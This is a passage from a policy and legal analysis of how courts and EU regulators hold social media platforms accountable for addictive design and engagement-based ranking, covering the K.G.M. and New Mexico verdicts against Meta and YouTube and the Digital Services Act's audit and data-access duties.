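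Meta argued before the trial that infinite scroll had merely led K.G.M. to other people's content. Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected this in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025). She reasoned that a feature can do harm by driving someone to keep watching, even if what they watch is harmful too. K.G.M. had testified that both infinite scroll and YouTube's autoplay harmed her. On the claim about warnings, nobody disputed that K.G.M.'s mother had learned of the dangers from a television programme, long after her daughter started using the apps. The mother testified that she would never have given her daughter a phone if she had known about them earlier.

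At the trial, Judge Kuhl told the jurors that they could not hold a company liable for carrying other people's content or for recommending it. They could hold Instagram liable for making its feed endless, but not for the content its ranking formula put there.

The plaintiff's evidence of what the companies knew included internal documents and whistleblower testimony, according to the law firm Joseph Greenwald & Laake. Her lawyers compared the companies' techniques with those of tobacco firms and slot machine designers. Mark Zuckerberg and Adam Mosseri, by then the head of Instagram, testified. Meta argued that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". Google's spokesman said the case was based on a misunderstanding of YouTube, which he called a streaming platform, not a social media site.

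### What the jury decided about fault

Fortune (2026) reported that the jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days. On 25 March 2026, ten of the twelve sided with K.G.M. on every question about negligence and warnings. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta has the same seven questions on these issues as the form for YouTube. One is whether the company knew, "or should it reasonably have known", that its design was likely to be dangerous to minors. A yes covers both a company that had read the research and one that should have done it but never did.

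Some accounts of the verdict go further than the verdict forms. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in a landmark social media addiction* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reported that the jury decided the companies had designed their platforms to hook young users, but no question on the forms asked about that. The law firm Hollingsworth LLP writes that the jury found the companies knew their designs were probably dangerous, but the forms' wording about knowledge leaves this open.

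On a separate form, the jurors made a more serious finding, by clear and convincing evidence, that each company had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud", which allowed them to award punitive damages. In California law, malice covers both intent to injure and despicable conduct in wilful and conscious disregard of other people's safety. Kuhl later upheld the award against Meta on the ground of conscious disregard, according to the Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a statement by lawyers on the winning side. The Model Penal Code classes conscious disregard as recklessness, so the harm was foreseen but not intended.

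The jury awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation and assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 per cent to YouTube. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) gives the punitive damages as $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. These sums hardly matter to either company, but the verdict is important because this was one of three test cases, with thousands of similar suits waiting.

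On 9 June, Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She found substantial evidence that Meta's design features caused the harm "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared," according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July and that Google said YouTube would appeal too.

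### Deception first, then nuisance

Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, sued Meta in December 2023. In the first of the case's two phases, a jury decided whether Meta had broken the Unfair Practices Act, a consumer protection law, by misleading people about how safe its platforms were. The jury took less than a day, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026), and on 24 March it found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, $375 million in all. The judge had told the jurors to count the New Mexicans under 18 who used the platforms because they hadn't been properly informed of the risks, or who wouldn't have used them if they had been.

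In the second phase, Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the state's public nuisance claim without a jury. He ruled against Meta on 6 August in the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). A *public nuisance* is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole community, such as polluting a river or blocking a road. It differs from negligence and deception in its requirements for the defendant's state of mind.

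| Claim | State of mind | What else the plaintiff must show |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company knew or should have known of the danger | A lack of reasonable care that harmed this person |
| Deception | The company knowingly misled people, and wilfully if it is to pay penalties | Misleading statements or omissions about the product |
| Public nuisance under New Mexico's statute | The company knowingly created or maintained the condition | Injury to public health, safety or welfare, or interference with public rights |
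| Public nuisance at common law | No requirement of knowledge | Unreasonable interference with a right common to the public |

The last row comes close to outcome-based accountability. A company that had behaved honestly, and did not know its product was harming a town, might still have to repair the harm. But fault still matters, because the interference must be "unreasonable". Biedscheid treated the jury's finding of 75,000 violations as evidence that Meta's interference was unreasonable. He also found that Meta had met the statute's stricter test, so he did not have to decide whether a company that was unaware of the harm would be liable.

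Meta's internal documents supplied most of the evidence that it knew. These are among the ones Biedscheid cites:

| Date | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Internal report | Autoplay, endless scroll and low-value notifications are "addictive-like" |
| June 2019 | Internal assessment | 26 per cent of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers |
| May 2020 | "Teen Fundamentals" presentation | Teenagers' immature judgement leaves them "very vulnerable"; fewer notifications mean less time spent |
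| October 2020 | Employee's chat message | The "People You May Know" feature led to 80 per cent of the adult–minor connections that broke the rules |
| August 2022 | "Late Night Use" presentation | 18.3 per cent of weekly teenage Instagram users show behaviour associated with problematic use |
| June 2023 | "Youth Well-being" presentation | Ranking for teenagers is "especially driven by engagement terms" |

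The recommendation of teenagers to predators began as an emergent harm, one that could arise without anyone programming it. Arturo Bejar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that the product is very good at connecting people with their interests, including when the interest is little girls. After June 2019, though, Meta had its own measurement of the problem, so any later recommendation of this kind was foreseen.

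Compulsive use is harder to classify. If teenagers spent the same hours on Instagram and felt fine afterwards, Meta would lose nothing it valued, so the distress looks like a side effect. Lost sleep is more closely tied to what the company wanted, because the extra time a teenager spends on the app at two in the morning comes out of their sleep. The 2020 presentation shows that Meta understood notifications as a way to get users to spend more time on the app, but it does not show that anyone wanted children to be tired.

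### Meta's factory

During the second phase, Meta's lawyers compared the company to a factory that pollutes the air. They argued that a court may order the factory to stop the emissions and repair the damage, but may not demolish it, interfere with what it makes, or bill it for illnesses it did not cause. Biedscheid accepted the comparison and used it against them. In his reading, the platforms are the factory, the posts and advertisements are its product, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children are the pollution, which spreads beyond the site because schools, hospitals and police have to deal with it.

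Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into an *abatement fund*, money set aside to reduce the nuisance. Of this, $420 million is for treatment and $90 million is for screening. The state's expert had proposed a 15-year plan that included new health centres. Biedscheid cut it to five years and left out the centres, because he thought the longer plan would treat harms that do not yet exist. He also reduced the sum because other companies share the blame. With the jury's penalties, Meta owes $942 million, about 1.6 per cent of its 2025 profit, which was roughly $60 billion according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026).

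The rest of the order governs how Instagram and Facebook treat users in New Mexico for five years.

| Subject | Ordered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | No push notifications to minors at night or in school hours, with exceptions; like counts hidden by default; at most 90 hours a month on both platforms together | Changes to infinite scroll and autoplay |
| Contact with adults | Teenagers' accounts private by default and never recommended to unconnected adults, who also may not message them | A ban on encrypted messages on Facebook |
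| Age | Better estimates of age; accounts of suspected under-13s marked for deletion unless they prove otherwise | Compulsory identification for the youngest users |
| Chatbots | No romantic or sexual exchanges with minors | |
| Ranking | Weekly links to safety information for minors | Any change to the design of the algorithms |
| Oversight | Reports to the court twice a year | An independent child safety monitor |

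Nearly all of these are *conduct rules*, which require or forbid a particular practice. The time limit is closer to a *metric rule*, which sets a value that the platform must reach or stay within. It would affect only heavy users. The 1 per cent of New Mexico's teenagers who spend longest on Facebook use it for at least 290 minutes a day, or about 145 hours in a 30-day month, so the limit would cut their time by more than a third.

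The order also requires Meta to raise its rate of detecting new child abuse images by at least 5 per cent over the five years. Meta reports the starting rate itself, so a low first figure would make the target easier to meet. The order doesn't define the rate, and nobody can count the images Meta fails to detect.

Biedscheid left the algorithms alone for two reasons. The state's requests were "vague and aspirational", and granting them would be like putting the company in receivership. The changes would also affect which content people see, and so would probably violate Section 230 and the First Amendment. For infinite scroll and autoplay, he added a third reason, that restricting only Meta would send users to competitors that were not defendants.

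The first reason is the most instructive. Arvind Narayanan, who testified for the state, had suggested that Meta could give more weight to well-being, ask users what they value, or measure value over longer periods. An engineer could sensibly pursue these suggestions, but a judge cannot enforce them without a numerical standard. The judge refused the monitor for the same reason. A factory monitor compares the air with a known limit, but the state's monitor would have had to choose both what to measure and what limits to set. In the housing case, by contrast, the Justice Department had got Meta to accept a formula for measuring the gap between two audiences, which a reviewer could check.

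The order is also not entirely consistent. Biedscheid wrote that he was granting no relief on the algorithms' design, but he banned algorithmic recommendations that connect adults with teenagers, which he found create the most significant risk of exploitation. That ban restricts what a recommender may output. He apparently treated recommending people as different from recommending posts.

Meta has said it will also appeal this case. If it posts a bond, the five-year period pauses until the appeals end. PBS reports that many of the measures depend on strong age verification, which federal children's privacy law restricts for the children who need it most. KANW (2026) reports that Torrez called the judgment historic but complained that decades-old laws still limit what his office can do.

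### The neutral algorithm in American law

Platforms often describe their algorithms as neutral, meaning that the software gives each user what that user seems to want. American courts have treated this description as a defence in some cases and as a weakness in others.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for aiding and abetting the group, whose posts the companies' algorithms had recommended. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. Justice Clarence Thomas called the algorithms "agnostic" about content, since they matched any kind of material with the users most likely to view it. The companies knew that terrorists used their services, but aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong. Negligence does not, so such general knowledge matters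 more in a case like K.G.M.'s.

A feed's neutrality could weaken a platform's First Amendment defense under *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Texas and Florida laws that limited content moderation. The Supreme Court said that compiling a feed according to a platform's own content standards is protected expression, but it expressly did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' online behavior. If such a feed expresses nobody's views, the First Amendment may protect it less or not at all.

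A few weeks later, in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia relied on *Moody* to rule against TikTok. A ten-year-old girl had accidentally hanged herself after TikTok showed her a video of a "blackout challenge". The judges held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expressive activity, so TikTok was not protected by Section 230, which covers only information that somebody else provides. Other courts disagree. In 2025 another federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred a suit over the posts that Facebook had recommended to the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston.

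A platform that wants protection under both the First Amendment and Section 230 has to describe its algorithm in two ways. The First Amendment probably covers a ranking that expresses the company's judgement, but under *Anderson*, Section 230 does not. If the ranking only follows users' behaviour, the company looks passive, as in *Taamneh*, but it may have no speech of its own to protect. Meta has recently stressed the first description. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), filed against a California law on teenagers' accounts, says that algorithms designed by its employees curate its feeds. Before the K.G.M. trial, Meta also called its choices about organising posts "protected expressive activity", while claiming Section 230 protection.

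In New Mexico, Biedscheid found no binding precedent on the point. He relied on *Anderson* and on a 2025 decision in which Nevada's highest court let a claim about TikTok's addictive design proceed because the claim rested on a duty to provide a reasonably safe app. He held that Section 230 did not protect Meta from liability, but then cited it as a reason not to order changes to the algorithms. If *Anderson* is right about recommendations, only the First Amendment could justify that refusal.

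California's legislature tried to settle the question of knowledge in a 2025 bill, SB 771, which would have treated a platform as having actual knowledge of how its own algorithms work, including how they deliver content to some users and not to others. The bill would have let people seek civil penalties from large platforms whose algorithms helped to violate state civil rights laws, for instance by spreading threats. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, calling it premature until the state knew whether existing civil rights laws were enough.

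The presumption would have addressed Mihailis Diamantis's worry about companies that leave decisions to software, and removed much of their incentive not to measure their systems' effects. But a company can know how its system works, in that it knows the weights and training data, without knowing that the system sends threats to a particular group. If courts applied the presumption only to the mechanism, plaintiffs would still have to prove that the company foresaw the harm. If courts applied it to every effect, the law would treat emergent harm as though the company had foreseen it, and openly imposing liability for outcomes would be more honest.

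### Whether design is speech

Critics of both verdicts say that the distinction between design and content is a trick to avoid Section 230. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) argues that nobody would become addicted to an Instagram on which every video showed paint drying, even with the same infinite scroll and notifications. The article also quotes the law professor Eric Goldman, who calls the distinction "illusory" because a platform's product consists of other people's content and the platform's own decisions about how to present it. Calvert's survey of the critics includes the constitutional scholar Erwin Chemerinsky's point that television series and novels also use cliffhangers to keep people watching or reading.

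The drying paint example shows that the harm requires content, which few people would deny, but not that the design contributes nothing. A sticking accelerator is still a defect, even though it is harmless in a car with no petrol. Kuhl made the same argument in legal terms, citing earlier decisions that a platform does not gain immunity just because the harm would not have occurred without someone else's content. Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?* accepts that the First Amendment should protect recommendations of lawful content, but denies that every design decision in an app is an editorial one.

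A workable test is whether the company could remove the danger without changing which posts people see or in what order. Silencing notifications at night and hiding like counts both pass. Infinite scroll should pass too, since a "show more" button after every fifty posts would leave the ranking intact. By this test, Kuhl was right to let a jury consider infinite scroll, and Biedscheid was too cautious in grouping it with content. A ranking formula fails because any change to its weights changes the order of the posts. The critics' argument is therefore strongest when applied to ranking, which Kuhl's instructions already excluded.

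Calvert (2026), in *Lessons from New Mexico*, separately objects to judges using nuisance law to force design changes on businesses that deal in speech. Biedscheid shared some of that concern, writing that regulation of industry-wide features belongs to legislatures and the executive.

### Whether the platforms cause the harm

The parties disputed the science most fully in New Mexico, where the state had to explain the mental health of a whole population. Major depressive episodes among the state's young people more than doubled between 2013–14 and 2022–23. In a 2023 survey, high school students who used social media more than once an hour were 36 per cent more likely than others to have symptoms of depression, and 25 per cent more likely to have attempted suicide.

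Zachary Ward, an expert in health science, used the same survey to estimate that 21 per cent of children aged 11 to 17 with a mental health concern would not have had it without social media, after adjusting for other factors the survey recorded. These children make up one in ten of all children that age. The psychologist Jean Twenge testified that most studies following teenagers over time find that social media use leads to depression, and that people who cut back in experiments become less lonely and less depressed.

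An estimate like Ward's depends heavily on how much of a correlation is causal. The usual formula is

share of cases caused = *p*(*r* − 1) ÷ (1 + *p*(*r* − 1))

where *p* is the proportion of people exposed and *r* is how many times likelier the exposed are to have the condition. Suppose 60 per cent of students are heavy users and *r* is 1.36, the survey's figure for depression. Social media then accounts for about 18 per cent of cases. But unhappy teenagers may also spend more time on their phones. If that explains half of the difference, the true *r* is 1.18 and the share falls to about 10 per cent. A survey taken in a single year cannot show which came first, and statistical adjustment can only deal with factors that somebody asked about.

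Meta called three experts who testified that the studies do not definitively establish that social media causes mental health problems. A fourth criticised Ward's analysis. Biedscheid found their approach too restrictive and preferred to weigh the evidence as a whole. He also noted that the first three do not regularly treat patients, which has little bearing on an argument about statistics. A better answer is that Meta could lose even if its experts are right about the state of the science, because a civil court does not need a definitive result. It decides what is more likely than not, and whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial cause among others.

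The state's evidence also left a gap between harm from social media in general and harm from Meta in particular. A 2024 survey found that 73 per cent of American teenagers used YouTube every day and 57 per cent used TikTok, compared with 50 per cent for Instagram and 20 per cent for Facebook. To connect the harm to Meta, Biedscheid relied partly on school staff, who testified that Instagram caused them more problems than any other platform. Their testimony is useful evidence about bullying and distraction, but school staff cannot see which app caused a student's depression. Ward's figures also cover social media use as a whole, so they can't be used to separate the effects of endless scrolling from those of unpleasant posts.

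The evidence on sexual exploitation was much stronger. Meta's own records linked a named feature to contact between adults and minors, and the danger of such contact is clear without a population study.

K.G.M. had to prove harm only to herself, not an average effect across users, but this raised the question of other causes. The Wall Street Journal's editors, whom Calvert quotes, pointed out that she had been exposed to domestic abuse as a young child, which can increase vulnerability to mental illness. Under the usual legal rule, which Biedscheid applied to New Mexico's teenagers, a defendant is liable for the harm it causes even if the person was already vulnerable. That rule helps a plaintiff only once she has shown that the platform made things worse. As evidence of this, the jury had K.G.M.'s own testimony and an expert's opinion that such features can cause such harm.

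Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) quotes the clinical psychologist Jacqueline Nesi, who thinks "addiction" may be the right word for a small number of people who cannot stop despite serious damage to their lives, but is wrong for the vast majority. She thinks reserving the word for those few strengthens the case against the platforms. If she is right, the individual suit in Los Angeles fits the science better than New Mexico's claim about a whole generation, provided the jury was right about K.G.M. Her view also implies that studies of average users could miss the harm, as they could with extreme videos on YouTube.

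### Disclosure as an audit

Outsiders could have found part of this evidence themselves. In 2019 a researcher could have created adult accounts, followed teenagers with them, and recorded whom Instagram recommended next. Such an audit would not have shown that Meta had already run its own test, or that "People You May Know" accounted for 80 per cent of the forbidden contacts, because that figure requires a record of all of them. Unlike the studies of YouTube and X, the documents show by what date somebody inside the company knew about the problem.

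The documents are less reliable as measurements. The 80 per cent figure comes from one employee's message, and behaviour "associated with problematic use" is not a diagnosis. Lawyers on each side choose the documents that help them, much as Nick Clegg accused reporters of doing with Facebook's leaked files. A trial at least lets the company answer under oath and add its own documents, as Meta did with the presentation on late-night use.

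The delay is the worst feature of this kind of audit. The 2018 report on addictive features took eight years to become a basis for findings against Meta, and the 2019 assessment of groomers took seven. K.G.M. was about twelve in 2018. The audit also depends on a case reaching trial, so the jury in Los Angeles never gave a verdict on TikTok or Snap. Companies that expect lawsuits also have the reason Zuckerberg described in 2021 to avoid doing research.

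Biedscheid's order is a small improvement for New Mexico. It requires Meta to keep its research library of platform content open to qualified researchers, and university review boards, instead of Meta, will decide who qualifies. Researchers can then study what people post without suing, but the order gives them no right to see Meta's A/B tests or launch decisions.

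## The EU's Digital Services Act and AI Act: duties that do not depend on intent

The American trials depended on what Meta and Google knew or should have known. By contrast, the European Union's 2022 Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to look for harm their services may cause and to reduce it, whether or not anyone at the company intended or had noticed the harm. These duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population.

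### Five duties

In the text published by the Council of the EU, five articles bear directly on ranking.

| Article | What the platform must do |
|---|---|
| 34 | Assess the "systemic risks" that stem from the design, functioning or use of its service, every year and before launching anything likely to have a critical impact on them |
| 35 | Take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks |
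| 37 | Pay for an independent audit at least once a year |
| 38 | Offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling |
| 40 | Give regulators and approved researchers access to data |

The systemic risks fall into four groups: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights, such as non-discrimination; harm to elections and public debate; and harm to public health, minors and people's physical or mental well-being. The platform has to consider how the design of its recommender influences each risk. The preamble adds that platforms may need to "correct the criteria used in their recommendations". In a ranking formula, those criteria are the predicted actions and their weights, which Judge Biedscheid in New Mexico declined to interfere with.

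Article 38 is a narrow conduct rule that requires platforms to offer a version of the feed that does not use profiling, which means using personal data to predict characteristics such as a person's interests. This version could list posts newest first, but it could also rank them by overall popularity, which is still engagement ranking. Users must be able to reach it directly from the feed, though the platform need not make it the default. The field experiments on Facebook and X suggest that its benefits will be limited.

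### Where intent drops out and where it returns

The preamble to the Digital Services Act gives, as one example of a risk to children, interfaces that "intentionally or unintentionally exploit the weaknesses and inexperience of minors". Article 34 covers "any actual or foreseeable negative effects" on rights, elections or health. Foreseeability is a familiar test from negligence law, but the word "actual" extends the duty to effects that no competent engineer would have predicted. Emergent harm therefore comes within the duty as soon as it occurs.

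The Act still does not hold platforms accountable for outcomes alone. A platform must look for risks "diligently", and its remedies must be "reasonable", so a company has a defence if it searched properly and missed something, or found a harm that it could not reasonably remove. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has to show that the search or the remedy was poor, but it does not need an injured plaintiff or proof of anyone's state of mind.

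Fault returns when the Commission wants to impose a fine.

| Step the Commission can take | Must it show intention or negligence? | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Find a breach and order the platform to end it (Article 73) | No | |
| Charge the platform for each day it fails to obey (Article 76) | No | 5% of average daily turnover |
| Fine the platform for the breach (Article 74) | Yes | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |

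The intention or negligence in Article 74 relates to the breach, not the harm. A company that deliberately skips a risk assessment infringes the Act intentionally, even if it means its users no harm. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites a report that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, hoped for a turnover of up to $186 billion in 2025. On that figure, the largest fine would be about $11 billion and the largest daily payment about $25 million, so the daily payments would equal the fine after 438 days. A company that proved it had been neither negligent nor dishonest would escape the fine, but it would still have to change the product, and refusing could cost it just as much.

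### An audit from contract to publication

The platform chooses and pays its own auditor. Article 37 sets rules meant to limit this conflict of interest. The auditor may not sell the platform other services connected with the audited matters in the twelve months before or after the audit. Its fee cannot depend on the result, and it cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. An auditor that could earn fees for ten years still has a reason to avoid displeasing the platform. In the American housing settlement, by contrast, the Justice Department had to approve the reviewer that Meta proposed.

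The auditor tests whether the platform has complied with its duties under the Digital Services Act and with any codes of conduct it has signed. The auditor can demand all relevant data, enter the premises and question staff. For a recommender, the data could include the company's records of its algorithm tests, which outside researchers have almost never seen.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2023), which sets the rules for these audits, requires a "reasonable level of assurance", which auditors use to mean high but not absolute confidence that their conclusion is right. Suppose a platform launched hundreds of important features in a year and skipped the risk assessment for one in twenty. An auditor who checks 59 launches at random has a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one omission. This kind of assurance is easy to define when auditors are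 checking whether a document exists, but much harder when they are judging whether a feed damages people's mental health, because that cannot be determined from a sample of documents.

The auditor's report gives one of three opinions: positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the auditor could not examine something, the report must explain why. Suppose that on 1 September an auditor delivers a negative report because the platform never tested its recommender on teenagers' accounts. By 1 October the platform must adopt the auditor's recommendations, or justify its refusal in writing and describe any alternative measures. By 1 December it must publish the audit, its reply and its own risk assessment. It may remove confidential passages from the public version, but it must send the complete version to the Commission with its reasons for the removals.

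According to Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, TikTok, Amazon, Meta and others published their first risk assessments and audits in late 2024. A second round was due a year later. A positive audit opinion on Article 34 means that the company assessed its risks as the law requires, not that the auditor measured the recommender's effects on people or found the feed safe.

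### One risk turned into a test

In *Auditing Recommender Systems*, Meßmer and Degeling (2023) worry about "audit-washing", in which platforms use shallow audits to legitimise what they already do. To counter this, they propose breaking each abstract risk down into *scenarios* specific enough to test. Each scenario specifies the people affected, the harm, the part of the platform involved and the wider consequence. The process they propose has four steps: plan, define the scenarios, measure, and evaluate.

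One of their examples is a young adult in a personal crisis whose feed shows them too much material about self-harm, which could lead to more young adults having such crises. The figures and details that follow are invented.

An audit starts with planning because a platform has many algorithms. A video app may have separate recommenders for its home feed, search page and next clip, each with its own team and objectives. The auditor chooses the home feed and consults its developers, lawyers, clinicians and people who have been through such a crisis.

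The scenario then becomes a hypothesis: if a user watches twenty videos about despair to the end, such videos will make up more than 10 per cent of the next 300, or appear more than five times in a row. The auditor tests this with sock-puppet accounts, half of which watch those twenty videos while the other half watch twenty about cooking. After the platform changes its ranking to break up repetitive sequences, the auditor repeats the test.

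| Next 300 videos | Cooking accounts | Despair accounts | Despair accounts after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share about despair or self-harm | 2% | 24% | 8% |
| Longest unbroken run | 1 | 14 | 3 |

The original feed fails both tests and the altered one passes both. This result is far more useful than a statement that the company "takes well-being seriously". It can also be compared across years and platforms, which Meßmer and Degeling regard as a main advantage of their method.

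But the test measures only exposure, not whether such a feed makes real people in a crisis worse. To learn that, the platform would have to leave the change switched off for a random group and survey both groups months later. The auditor also chose the 10 per cent limit, and the Act does not specify one. The altered feed would fail with a limit of 5 per cent.

### Whether "systemic risk" is too vague to audit

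*The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* describes the Act's list of risks as long, broad and ambiguous. Meßmer and Degeling accept part of this criticism. An auditor can use existing databases to check for images of child abuse, but several disciplines define psychological well-being or civic debate in different and sometimes contradictory ways.

One response would be to set fixed benchmarks. But the DSA Observatory's *The DSA's Systemic Risk Framework* reports a discussion in which many participants preferred to keep the concept of systemic risk open, since an early definition might leave out risks nobody has thought of yet. Marsh (2024), in *Researching Systemic Risks under the Digital Services Act*, found that researchers were willing and able to work on possible cases despite the vagueness, and that many of their difficulties were practical rather than conceptual.

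Both sides are right about different tasks. A researcher can study what a feed shows to unhappy people without a legal definition of systemic risk, but an auditor who must end a report with "positive" or "negative" needs a standard. If the law does not supply one, the easiest to use is the platform's own, and the company then largely decides the standard it is audited against.

National regulators and the Commission could fill the gap through their joint body, the European Board for Digital Services, which must publish best practices in an annual report. But *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) found that the Board identified no good practices in its first report and declined to assess whether platforms were complying. The open definition would be easier to defend if the regulators had begun to say, case by case, how much of a given risk is too much.

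### TikTok, Meta and X

The Commission's individual cases are the likeliest source of such standards. Those most relevant to design and ranking are in the table.

| Platform | Subject | Step |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Points that users of TikTok Lite earned for watching and liking videos | Binding commitment to withdraw the scheme from the EU, August 2024 |
| TikTok | Infinite scroll, autoplay and the personalised feed | Preliminary finding of a breach, February 2026 |
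| TikTok | Protection of minors | Preliminary findings, July 2026 |
| TikTok | "Rabbit holes" in the For You feed | Preliminary finding of a breach, 6 November 2026 |
| Meta | Addictive design and rabbit holes affecting minors on Facebook and Instagram | Proceedings opened in May 2024 |
| X | The blue tick, the archive of advertisements and researchers' access to public data | Fine of €120 million, December 2025 |
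| X | Risks from its recommender | Inquiry widened in January 2026 to cover ranking based on Grok, the company's language model |

In February 2026 the Commission said that TikTok's endless supply of new videos could put people into "autopilot mode". It told the company to change the app's design or risk a fine. TikTok called the findings "categorically false". Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the Digital Services Act makes platforms "responsible for the effects they can have on ...". Her description is close to a definition of outcome-based accountability. It is somewhat broader than Articles 34 and 35, which require platforms to look for risks and take reasonable measures to reduce them.

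The November finding concerns the ranking itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a loop in which the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. One would expect this from any system that predicts engagement. It can happen without anyone at TikTok choosing sad videos, and the Commission doesn't allege that anyone did. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that the alleged breaches are failures to assess properly how the recommender creates or worsens the risk (Article 34) and to take effective measures against it (Article 35). She adds that the findings have implications for other large platforms with similar feeds.

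Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own risk assessments. In an American court, those assessments would be evidence that TikTok foresaw the harm, and perhaps central to the case. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission could establish a breach without them, although they would make negligence much easier to show when the Commission decides on a fine.

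TikTok can still examine the evidence and reply, so the findings are not final. European officials told reporters that this was the first time they had directly challenged the engagement-based recommender of a major social network, and that they were "addressing a business model". If that is correct, the inquiries into ranking at Meta and X had not reached that stage by November 2026. X's €120 million fine concerned other matters.

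In January 2025 the Commission ordered X to hand over internal documents about its recommender and recent changes to it, and to preserve documents about future changes. Records like these could settle whether X's tilt to the right came from an instruction by Elon Musk or from the optimiser. But the public may never learn the answer from this case, because the Commission has little reason to investigate intent. It can establish that X failed to assess or reduce a risk to elections without asking why the risk arose, and the Act bases the size of a fine on the nature, gravity, duration and recurrence of the breach.

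### Whether the duty rewards paperwork

Lawyers and consultants can produce a risk assessment without anyone changing the ranking algorithm. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law analysed the assessments that platforms wrote from 2023 to 2025 and found five major gaps, according to *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* by European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups. The centre concluded that the assessments in their current form are unlikely to provide meaningful transparency or accountability.

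The imaginary company described earlier illustrates the objection. An honest study of a risky feature would cost it $6 million on average, including repairs. Under a rule that punishes only known harm, the company can save that money by skipping the study, but under the DSA, skipping it is itself a breach. If the company's turnover is $2 billion, the maximum fine is $120 million, so skipping the study costs more on average than doing it if the chance of receiving that fine exceeds 5 per cent. The chance is surely higher than that, because regulators will notice a missing report.

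But suppose a consultant offers, for $200,000, a report that never examines the company's data and finds nothing. Buying it saves the company $5.8 million, and the company loses money on average only if the chance of the maximum fine is again about 5 per cent or more. The regulator would have to notice that the report has no substance, which is much harder than noticing that a report is missing. The Act has replaced an incentive not to study harm with an incentive to study it badly, and the new incentive is stronger when outsiders can't check the work.

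TikTok's case suggests that the duties in the Digital Services Act can sometimes produce evidence of a ranking algorithm's risks. The Act required TikTok to record some of those risks, and the Commission compared TikTok's analysis with its own investigation and found it inadequate. Platforms must keep the documents behind each assessment for at least three years, and these should include data on how algorithms were tested. The Commission can also order a company to explain how its recommender works and how it was tested. These requirements are a better source of evidence than waiting for a leak, as with Facebook in 2021, or for a trial, but the process is slow. The Commission opened its proceedings against TikTok in February 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach a preliminary finding on rabbit holes.

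Companies may also respond to the case by writing vaguer assessments, because a general sentence about well-being is harder to use as evidence than a table of night-time use by teenagers. Under the Act, the Commission can treat that vagueness as a failure of diligence, and its November finding on Article 34 suggests it is prepared to do so.

### What researchers can now ask for

Before the DSA, platforms had no general duty to share information with researchers, as *The legal significance of independent research based on Article 40 DSA* explains. Article 40 lets researchers who meet certain conditions use data that is already public on a platform, in real time where technically possible. It also lets "vetted" researchers apply for data that is not public.

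To be vetted, a researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, protect the data and publish the results free of charge. The regulator in the country where the platform is established decides whether the researcher qualifies, and if so sends the platform a request for the data. The platform then has 15 days to ask for a change to the request, which it can do only if it does not have the data or if handing it over would seriously endanger security or confidential information. It must suggest an alternative, and the regulator has another 15 days to rule.

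The second route could not work until the Commission had set technical rules. It adopted them in July 2025 in a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and they took effect on 29 October. Their preamble gives examples of what researchers may request, including data used to personalise recommendations and the results of A/B tests. A researcher could ask Meta for the results of a shelved trial of lower weights on comments, which until now only a whistleblower or a court could have revealed. The request must concern systemic risks in the EU. Article 40 does not allow researchers to run new experiments on a platform's users, so they cannot get results for a safer ranking that the company never tested.

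The simpler route, access to public data, has a discouraging record. The Commission fined X partly for obstructing such access, and in October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had breached the same duty.

### "The objective, or the effect"

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is mainly a law about the safety of AI products, but it also bans a few practices outright. One of the bans, in force since February 2025, covers manipulation. It applies to a system that meets all of the following conditions:

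- it uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive ones;
- its objective or its effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
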